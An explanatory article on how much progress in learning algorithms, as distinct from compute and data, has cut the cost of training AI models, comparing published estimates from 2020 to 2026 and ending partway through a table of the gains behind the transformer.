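# How advances in learning algorithms drive AI capability and shape the decisions of learned systems

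## What learning algorithms are and how they can improve

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data into a trained model, a set of numbers called parameters that a computer can use to label pictures, play a game or write text. Nearly all of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules by hand. Engineers choose a design for the network, supply examples, and let the algorithm adjust the parameters until the outputs fit the examples. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trace the advance of AI to three factors: new algorithms, more data, and more computation for training. It is hard to separate how much each factor contributes.

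### A very small language model

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is close to the smallest working example, a 200-line program that trains and runs a small version of the networks behind chatbots. It predicts letters, while large models predict words and pieces of words, but the procedure is the same.

The data are 32,000 first names. The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a digest of Karpathy's post, lists 27 symbols, which are the 26 letters plus a marker for where a name starts or ends. It describes an architecture, or network layout, with one layer and 4,192 parameters. Given the letters "mari", the network outputs the probability that each of the 27 symbols comes next.

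The objective is a single number, the loss, that measures how poor those probabilities were. If the network gave probability *p* to the symbol that came next, the loss for that prediction is −ln *p*, and the program averages this over the name. An untrained network spreads its probability about evenly, so *p* is near 1/27 and the loss is near ln 27, or 3.3. The program then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. A standard optimiser, Adam, moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the program repeats the process with the next name. After 1,000 steps, one per name, the loss has fallen to about 2.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 11 for the correct symbol.

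Training improves the values of the model's 4,192 numbers. The model can then generate names, letter by letter, that sound real but never existed; *MicroGPT Demystifying LLMs* gives "karia" as an example.

The remaining ingredient is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per symbol. If a name has seven symbols, microgpt needs fewer than 200 million operations, which a laptop can easily handle. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

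In this example, the learning algorithm is everything except the names and the operation count: the architecture, the objective, the optimiser, and settings such as how large the steps are and how they shrink during training. Karpathy remarks of his file that "Everything else is just efficiency," which is fair for a toy, but at 10^26 operations efficiency determines what anyone can afford to train.

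### From prediction to wanted behaviour

Developers of large language models run this procedure over enormous amounts of text and call it pre-training. A pre-trained model can continue text plausibly but may not answer questions well. Developers then train it further towards the behaviour they want, which is called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training, though more compute for pre-training continues to help.

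Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is called the reward, and the rule the model uses to pick its next action or word is called its policy.

Suppose someone took the trained microgpt and gave a reward of 1 to every name it generated that ended in "a" and 0 to the rest. After enough trials, the model would produce mostly names ending in "a", although nobody had added any names to the data. The reward would change what the system chooses, whether or not it got better at spelling names.

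A last piece of vocabulary is the scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to its training compute. For language models the usual form is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α),

where *L* is the loss, *C* the compute, and *E* a floor below which the loss does not go. The exponent α sets how fast the rest shrinks. With an α of 0.1, to take a round number, halving the part of the loss above the floor costs 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much compute. A better learning algorithm can lower *A*, so that every budget buys a lower loss, or it can raise α, and then the advantage grows as the budgets grow.

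### Algorithms, data and hardware

In microgpt, compute, data and algorithm are easy to tell apart. Training for 2,000 steps instead of 1,000 uses more compute, training on place names instead of first names changes the data, and switching optimisers changes the algorithm.

Hardware is the easier of the two to separate from algorithms at full scale, because researchers can count operations and ignore their price. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, had fallen by a factor of 10. For the same accuracy target, entrants in a public contest cut the cost in dollars by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. The dollar figure combines better algorithms with faster chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of each chip. Counting operations also means that some engineering gains are classed as hardware progress.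 Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reports that FlashAttention, which arranges one of a network's calculations to suit the chip, made some training set-ups run three times faster. Gains of this sort don't show up in a count of operations.

Data is the hardest part to classify. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use one of the strictest definitions. Their "training algorithm" includes the architecture and its components, the optimiser, the schedule of step sizes, and the split of a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. They treat better data selection separately. Drawing on other people's work, they estimate its contribution at no more than threefold, but they consider that estimate highly uncertain and leave it out of their totals.

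Most published figures are less strict. The typical method is to collect models released over several years, allow for the compute that went into each, and credit the remaining improvement to "algorithms", even though it also includes gains from better data. *AI software progress*, a page where the research organisation Epoch AI tracks these gains, counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together and notes that people often call the total "algorithmic progress". An essay in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter says that name is probably a misnomer. The total is better called "software progress", with "algorithmic progress" reserved for what a changed learning algorithm achieves with the same data and compute.

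Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in training data. He compares two openly released language models, Llama 2 and the later Qwen3, and says that Qwen3 is vastly better even though their architecture and training set-up are practically identical. He credits Qwen3's larger training set and, above all, its much closer focus on the skills that people test. He acknowledges that he is relying on experience in the field and has no detailed evidence. He proposes settling the question by training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with compute fixed, to see where the gains come from. The *Gradient Updates* essay finds his argument plausible but not conclusive, since some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' output still measured very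 fast progress.

Karpathy's nanochat, a small open language model, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering tuned to the chips 2.5, and better data 8. The data improved because GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from a curated collection of educational text. Byrnes did not check this split in detail, so the individual numbers are rough, but they show why it matters which gains are called algorithmic. On his figures, a study that counted operations would measure a 40-fold gain in software, which combines the factor of 5 from learning algorithms with the factor of 8 from data.

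Even a perfect experiment could not always show whether a gain came from the algorithm or the data, because some methods and data only work together. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The *Gradient Updates* essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That gain could be credited to a better algorithm or to better data. It is also partly a matter of accounting, since the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Reinforcement learning raises the same problem because it can only strengthen behaviour that already earns some reward. Millidge points out that it began to work on language models partly because better data had made the starting policies good enough to succeed occasionally.

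### Three ways an advance can matter

A better algorithm can most obviously reach the same result with less compute. The standard example starts with AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet correctly identified 79.1% of ImageNet photographs when allowed five guesses for each. Hernandez and Brown measured how few operations later networks needed to match that accuracy. By 2019, the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes over the photographs and used half as many operations per pass. Later researchers call this kind of reduction a compute-equivalent gain. Over the same years, cheaper hardware would have cut the cost 11-fold, on the historical trend of Moore's law.

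An advance can also allow a training run to succeed where it would otherwise fail. Batch normalisation, for example, keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range during training. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train ShuffleNet, an efficient image network, without it, the model did not learn at all. They made only a few attempts and suspected that carefully chosen starting values would have solved the problem, so this does not prove that batch normalisation was necessary. But a method that needs less careful handling is valuable to anyone about to commit a large budget to a single run. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the same research, notes that some improvements widen the range of settings under which a model trains stably. A measure based on the final, successful run misses that benefit because it leaves out the failed runs. More recently, *Musec* (September 2026)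 proposes a way to steady training with optimisers of the Muon type, which some developers now use in place of Adam.

Finally, a new algorithm may produce behaviour that the older method did not produce with any amount of compute people could obtain. Hernandez and Brown imagine simply enlarging DQN, an early system that learned games by reinforcement, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, the later program built for that game. They write that it "could easily have needed 1000x or more" compute, though nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes puts several recent changes to language models in the same category, including reinforcement learning from human ratings and the training behind reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. He doubts that "efficiency" describes what these changes did.

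New behaviour can partly be seen as a very large saving in compute, if the old method would have got there eventually. This is why "at an affordable cost" belongs in the description. But the size of the saving depends on the direction of the comparison. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* separates the compute that new algorithms save in matching an old result from the extra compute that old algorithms would need to match a new one. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 44 is of the first kind, which researchers can measure by training newer networks to match an older result. The second kind usually requires training runs that nobody can afford, so researchers have to extrapolate from a scaling law, and if the old method's performance levels off short of the target, no amount of compute would be enough. Hernandez and Brown thought their figure might strongly underestimate progress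 in image recognition, because it leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible.

### The claim about AGI

These distinctions bear on the strong claim that progress in learning algorithms determines what artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do. AGI here roughly means a system that matches skilled people across most intellectual work.

The evidence so far does not favour a simple version of the claim that better algorithms drive AI capability. Ho and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, judged that better algorithms had mattered less than increased compute over the previous decade. Gundlach and colleagues restate the underlying estimates as growth of about seven orders of magnitude in compute and a little over four in algorithmic efficiency. But the two gains multiply, and an algorithm that makes better use of scale makes every later increase in compute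 more valuable, so comparing their sizes can't show that the smaller one was unnecessary. The claim also requires that algorithms produced gains that better data could not have produced, and published figures are least informative on this point.

Whether the claim holds also depends on how AGI is defined. Authors differ on this, and the *Gradient Updates* essay discusses AGI's arrival without defining it. If AGI means covering enough skills, a company might in principle reach it with today's methods by paying experts for examples in one occupation after another, and the claim would be largely false. Millidge, by contrast, takes the need for all those expert examples as a sign that current systems lack the "critical core of learning" an actual AGI must have, and he doubts that adding data for one human skill after another would ever supply it.

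## How much compute a better algorithm saves

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving applies to one target, the accuracy of AlexNet. A more general measure is the new algorithm's compute-equivalent gain, *f*(*C*). If the old algorithm reaches some level of performance with compute *C*, the new one reaches the same level with *C*/*f*(*C*), so a gain of 4 means that the new algorithm needs a quarter of the compute. The gain is written as a function of *C* because it may differ between small and large training runs.

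Ho and Besiroglu estimated this gain for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, relative to the older designs in their data. Their estimate was 6.6 for a budget of 10^22 operations and 7.2 for 10^25. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from 3.3 to 45.7, which is a normal width in this field.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain. Suppose a laboratory needed 10^25 operations to reach a given loss last year, and this year's algorithm needs 2.5 × 10^24. The gain is 4. The laboratory also increases its training compute fivefold, to 5 × 10^25 operations. That is about how fast the largest training runs have grown each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the gain is still 4 at that size, the laboratory's effective compute is 4 × 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^26. Last year's algorithm would have needed that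 many operations for the same result, twenty times what the laboratory used a year ago. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, the increase removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor, since 20^(−0.1) is about 0.74.

The concept works badly for distilled models. Anson Ho points out in his essay for Epoch AI that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but if nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, it doesn't give a developer with 10^25 operations any abilities that the teacher lacks.

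Researchers could measure *f* directly by training old and new algorithms side by side at many compute budgets. That is expensive, so most published rates come from records of models that other people trained for other purposes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, which is to subtract the growth that capital and labour explain and credit the remainder to technology. In AI, the remainder is software progress, which includes better data.

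### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Ho and Besiroglu gathered test results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. Their method requires each model's loss, publication date, number of parameters *N* and amount of training text *D*, and they could find all four for 231 models. The models date from 2012 to 2023.

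They started from a scaling law that splits compute into its two components:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Then they assumed that better algorithms make a model behave as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. In year *Y*, a model with *N* parameters counts as having *N* · e^(*a*(*Y*−*Y*₀)), and its *D* words of training text count as *D* · e^(*b*(*Y*−*Y*₀)), where *Y*₀ is a reference year. Fitting the equation to the data gives values for *a* and *b*. If both were zero, model size and the amount of training text would explain all the improvement.

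Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the growth rates of effective model size (*N*) and effective data (*D*) add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In terms of doubling times, 1/*T*_compute = 1/*T*_size + 1/*T*_data. As a hypothetical example, if effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved roughly every 8 months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The NeurIPS version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. The March 2024 preprint had a much narrower 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, which widened when the data were updated. The paper compares around 90 versions of its equation, each checked on models left out of the fit. The preferred version predicted those models well,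 with an R² of about 0.91, but others that gave different rates did nearly as well.

Ho and Besiroglu's rate, extended back to 2014, implies that better algorithms have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. They are wary of that figure because their data show no saving of even 10,000-fold. Nobody in 2014 trained a model on a 2023 compute budget, so there is no direct comparison to check it against. They also warn that algorithms improved while compute budgets grew, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

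Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of what a chatbot can do, and most tests of harder skills stop being useful within a year or two because models reach the top scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases beyond the difficulty.

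They then wrote capability as *k* · ln(compute) + *b*, where *k* is how much capability rises with ln(compute) and *b* is the quality of the training recipe. They estimated *k* by comparing small and large models from the same family, which share a recipe, as each generation of Meta's Llama models does. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. This has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

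The weak point of the estimate is *k*, which is averaged over three Llama generations with four models each. The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on which generation is used. Llama 2 has a *k* of 0.20, which gives a rate of 4× a year. Llama 3.1 has a *k* of 0.12, which gives 20× a year, because if extra compute improves models less, better recipes must account for more of the improvement. The researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. Across all three generations, the uncertainty runs from 1× (no progress) to 50× a year.

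### Drawing lines through the cheapest models

The other method needs no equation for how capability depends on compute. An analyst picks a capability level, goes through the models in order of release, and keeps each one that reached the level with less training compute than any model before it. The analyst then plots the logarithm of these models' compute against release date and fits a line, whose slope is the yearly saving at that level. After repeating this for other levels, the analyst averages the slopes.

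Aaron Scher did this for models released between 2023 and 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk. He took compute figures from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The median slope was 16-fold a year. A weighted average that favoured the capability levels he trusted more was about 60-fold a year, which means the compute needed halved about every two months.

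One pair of models makes such rates easier to believe. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about 7.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a tenth of what it had used for Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months earlier, and the newer model did better. A tenfold saving in that time is equivalent to about 40-fold a year.

The individual slopes vary widely. One of Scher's capability levels gives a saving of 30,000-fold a year, and another gives barely twofold. Ho and colleagues ran a similar analysis as a check on their main method, and Epoch AI's table of estimates lists the result as 10-fold a year, with individual values from 2 to 400. Ho and colleagues considered this analysis less reliable than their main method. Scher disagrees, because the main method depends on twelve Llama models while the lines draw on many more. Both criticisms seem right, since the lines use more data and fewer assumptions,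 but each line passes through only a handful of models.

### Using prices instead

Developers often keep training compute secret, but the prices for using their models are public. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the number of words and pieces of words each model processed by the lowest price available. Pricing the whole benchmark matters because reasoning models can be cheap per word but expensive per answer.

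They fitted the logarithm of this cost to the benchmark score and the date, keeping only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. At a given score, costs fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because anyone may host them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year.

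This saving is in the compute used to run a trained model (inference), and it may differ from the saving in training. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual so that it needs less compute to run, which makes inference more efficient but training less efficient.

| Estimate | Data and period | What became cheaper | Factor per year | Interval or spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image networks, 2012–2019 | Training to AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 (44 in total) | None given |
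| Ho and Besiroglu | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Pre-training to a given loss | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks, to late 2025 | Training to a given capability | 6 | 1 to 50 across Llama families |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark costs, April 2024 to late 2025 | Running a model at a given score | 3 | 1.7 to 31 by score band, before the adjustments |
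| MIRI | Models of 2023–2025 | Training to a level already reached | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (80%) around an overall guess of 20 |

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares three well-known figures: Ho and Besiroglu's, which has a halving time of 8 months; the one from *The Price of Progress*, at 7½ months; and a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about 4-fold a year, which is a halving time of 6 months. The first figure is for training a model to predict text, the second is for running one, and the third is a guess, so their similarity could be a coincidence.

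### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 exists because the estimates measure different things. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. Frontier progress is how much the leading models would improve each year if their training compute stayed the same. Scher measured catch-up progress and does not claim that frontier progress is as fast.

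Developers who follow a leader know the result is possible, may have read how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. This is why Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models. Scher kept them, partly because outsiders often can't tell which models their developers distilled, and partly because future developers will have today's models to learn from. The second reason is a good one if the question is how soon a dangerous ability will take little compute to train. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain advanced AI, addresses this question because rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute stop working once a smaller run can produce a dangerous enough model. But a catch-up rate is probably too high for estimating how far a leading laboratory could get without buying more chips.

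A second problem is that a few unusual models can determine a slope. Each line starts with the first model to reach a given level, and that model may have used more compute than it needed. One of Scher's lines starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute. It is implausible that the field's algorithms improved that much in a week. In a more extreme case from Ho's essay, GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release, with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

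Inefficient models like these explain some of the high estimate of 60, but not the median of 16. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which critics also regard as inefficient, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median didn't change.

Errors in the compute figures can matter just as much. Choosing the model that used the least compute at each level also selects any model whose compute was underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year because of a couple of wrong entries, which he then corrected. He also had to leave out OpenAI's o1 because he had no good estimate of its compute. It may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, so including it might have made that line flatter.

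Estimates also disagree because they treat post-training differently. Ho and Besiroglu left it out on purpose, and their data end before reasoning models appeared. Later studies include some of the score gains from post-training but mostly omit the compute it uses, because developers publish little about it. Ho's table of estimates lists a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models also use far more compute when they answer, so counting only training compute overstates the saving, part of which is compute moved from training to use.

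Benchmarks may overstate how much better newer models are. Developers tune their models to popular tests, and they could not have tuned a 2023 model to a test from 2025. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since the models also improve on other tasks.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, give a stronger reason for doubt. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score a model could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute and the post-training methods of the time. On four of six benchmarks, a limit estimated from earlier models also fitted later ones closely, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. If compute requirements had fallen tenfold a year on all six, later models should have exceeded the old limits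 on every benchmark where scores weren't already near the maximum. A single yearly rate may be averaging fast progress on some skills with very little on others.

Some of the difference could also be a real change over time. Ho and Besiroglu's figure covers 2012 to 2023, and Scher's starts in 2023. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. However, when they ran the same test on simulated histories with no speed-up, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Their scale also measures overall capability, which depends on compute as well as algorithms.

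Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that models that assume this are wrong because past advances helped large training runs most.

### The selection-bias problem

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises the most serious objection to the fitted scaling laws. In Ho and Besiroglu's equation, all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year. But some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small trials.

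Two laboratories could release equally good models in the same year, even if one trained on a trillion words with an excellent algorithm and the other trained on ten trillion with a poor one. A statistical fit that doesn't account for the difference in algorithms will show no benefit from using ten times as much data.

This matters because of how the rate comes out of the equation. Whitfill simplifies to the case where only data limits performance:

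ln *L* = ln *B* − β ln *D* − β_year (*Y* − *Y*₀) − βε.

Here ε is the unobserved quality of a laboratory's algorithm relative to that year's average. The rate of progress is β_year/β, the amount of extra data equivalent to one year of progress. If laboratories with better algorithms use less data, the estimate of β is too small and progress looks too fast. If they instead collect more data, the estimate of β is too large because it includes some of the effect of their algorithms, and progress looks too slow.

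Whitfill gives some evidence that Ho and Besiroglu's estimate of progress is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary the data give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and Besiroglu's fit gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means they overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would turn a halving time of 8 months into 72 months, and compute requirements would fall by a factor of 1.12 a year instead of 2.8.

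That is probably too pessimistic. Whitfill calls it a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and Besiroglu attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Direct comparisons between models also suggest a rate above 1.12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the way MMLU scores rose with compute in earlier GPT models to estimate a saving of two- to fivefold a year. One comparison proves little about the average, but it makes a rate near 1.12 unlikely, at least if the total includes gains from better data.

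Even so, a moderate bias would make the estimates unreliable. Whitfill simulated the problem using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and Besiroglu's study, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 93% when the hidden quality of algorithms had a correlation of −0.5 with the amount of data, and 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

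The Llama comparisons in the *Rosetta Stone* paper avoid part of this problem because models within one family share the same recipe, so a larger budget can't coincide with a worse algorithm. However, they include only twelve models. Drawing lines avoids estimating β, but Grok 3 shows how the same problem can still arise. When a developer reaches a new level simply by using more compute, the next model to reach it looks like a large gain in efficiency. Whitfill suggests running experiments that deliberately vary compute or algorithms, or finding cases where something unrelated to a laboratory's algorithms changed how much compute it used.

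### Estimates from 2026

Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviewed the evidence, including Whitfill's criticism of his own work, in a February 2026 Epoch AI essay. His best guess is that software progress is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, counting all training compute, including post-training. He calls the evidence shoddy and says the numbers could change from one day to the next. He thinks progress is at least severalfold a year because different methods, each with its own faults, keep giving fast rates, and individual cases such as gpt-oss-20b also suggest fast progress.

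The interval is easier to defend than the central figure of 10, which is above the main results of both studies he worked on and below Scher's. He shows no calculation for it. A reader who gives more weight to catch-up evidence could reasonably choose a higher figure. For the frontier rate of pre-training alone, a figure nearer 3 is better supported, although that evidence mostly predates 2024.

Other summaries from 2026 report different parts of the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year and cites a single study from 2024. *The Closing Window*, published in August, gives 3 to 60, with Scher's result at the top. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject runs to September 2026 and includes no estimate of the rate later than Ho's.

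The latest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 27 October 2026), is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year. The range is 1.5 to 7.5, and the central estimate is 0.92 on a natural-log scale. It pools four measurements of how quickly compute requirements fall for a fixed set of tasks. The main one is the threefold figure from *The Price of Progress*, and the other three concern training.

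Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, wants to know how much work a fixed stock of chips could do if AI systems took over AI research. The compute needed to run a model therefore matters more to him than the compute needed to train it, and he counts learning to do an entirely new task separately, as capability. So his 2.5 doesn't refute Ho's 10, and their ranges overlap between 2 and 7.5. Tadepalli notes that published rates of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude. In his simulations of whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips or people, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing his five other inputs together would remove 24%.

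## Where the measured savings came from

To find out which inventions produced the savings, researchers have to train models with old and new methods and compare them, because a yearly rate of software progress doesn't separate each invention's contribution. Gundlach and colleagues did this with small language models. Two changes account for most of the gain they reconstruct for 2012 to 2023. The larger is the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer.

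### What the transformer changed

The LSTM (long short-term memory) was a leading design for text before 2017. It reads one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-length list of numbers called the state. At each token it calculates "gates", values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the state to erase, how much new information to add and how much to use for the next prediction. It then carries the updated state to the next token.

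In the sentence "The keys that the porter left on the counter by the door were missing", predicting "were" rather than "was" requires information that the subject is plural. An LSTM has to record this when it reads "keys" and preserve it through ten more updates, in a state that also has to hold everything else the LSTM retains about the text.

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It keeps a separate record of every earlier token and consults those records directly, through an operation called attention. For each token *i* the network computes three lists of numbers: a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. It compares the current query with the key of each token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the values:

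*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*), output = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ,

where *d* is the length of each query and key, and the sums run over the tokens up to *i*. Training adjusts the numbers that produce queries and keys, so that a position where a verb is due can give a large weight to the subject, however many words lie between them.

The change also made training easier to run on modern chips. An LSTM can't process token 500 until it has finished token 499. During training the whole text is already available, so a transformer can process all its tokens at once, which suits chips that perform thousands of multiplications in parallel. But the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. The comparisons that follow count operations, so they leave out the benefit of working in parallel.

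### Small changes that overlap

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

Most components mattered little. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising the signals before each block of the network instead of after it. Using the optimiser AdamW instead of plain gradient descent saved a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of marking word order saved a factor of 1.44. A newer activation function (the simple formula applied to signals inside the network) saved a factor of 1.17. Different schedules for shrinking the step size made less than a 5% difference.

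The combined savings were smaller still. When the researchers reverted four components at once to approximate a 2017 transformer, the modern version was 1.33 times as efficient, although the separate results multiply to 3.55. Over the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one modern component from a network designed around it similarly makes that component look more valuable than it was.

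Adding published estimates for changes the experiments didn't cover, including better data, would raise the total gain at this scale to about 76-fold. Ho and Besiroglu's rate implies a 22,000-fold gain, which is nearly 300 times as large.

### A gain that grows with compute

The missing factor could come from improvements that matter more in larger training runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, then fitted a scaling law to the best results at each compute budget *C* of 10^16 operations or more. Above a floor of 1.9, the LSTM's loss fell as 39.7 · *C*^(−0.067) and the modern transformer's as 86.2 · *C*^(−0.093).

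The unequal exponents are what make the gain grow. Write the old method's loss above the floor as *a*₁*C*^(−α₁) and the new method's as *a*₂*C*^(−α₂). If the old method uses compute *C*, the new one matches it with some smaller amount *C*′, where

*a*₂*C*′^(−α₂) = *a*₁*C*^(−α₁), so *C*′ = (*a*₂/*a*₁)^(1/α₂) · *C*^(α₁/α₂).

The compute-equivalent gain is *C*/*C*′, or

*f*(*C*) = (*a*₁/*a*₂)^(1/α₂) · *C*^(1 − α₁/α₂).

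If the two exponents are equal, the power of *C* is zero and the transformer's advantage is the same at every scale. With exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, the power is 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the advantage. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

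The small components, by contrast, gave roughly the same saving at every scale the researchers tested. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, and changing the optimiser made little difference to the slope.

A gain that grows with compute is hard to recognise early. The two fitted curves, if extended to lower compute, cross near 10^13 operations, and below that point the LSTM would do better. A laboratory that screened ideas only in very small runs could therefore discard one that would do better in large runs.

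### Splitting the budget between size and text

The other large change was in how developers divided compute between model size and training text, with the network's design left the same. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a bigger model or a smaller one on more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model bigger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, whose model was called Chinchilla, found that size and text should grow about equally, so ten times as much compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each.

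Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, an incomplete count of parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The mistake wasted little compute at first and more as compute budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that puts the saving from the corrected rule at about 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7-fold at 10^23. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the correction took until 2022 because it didn't matter much before then and finding it required a whole series of expensive runs.

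Gundlach and colleagues then combined the gains for a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. They included a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts, which they took from other people's work. Mixture-of-experts divides part of the network into many sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the total, in logarithms |
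|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
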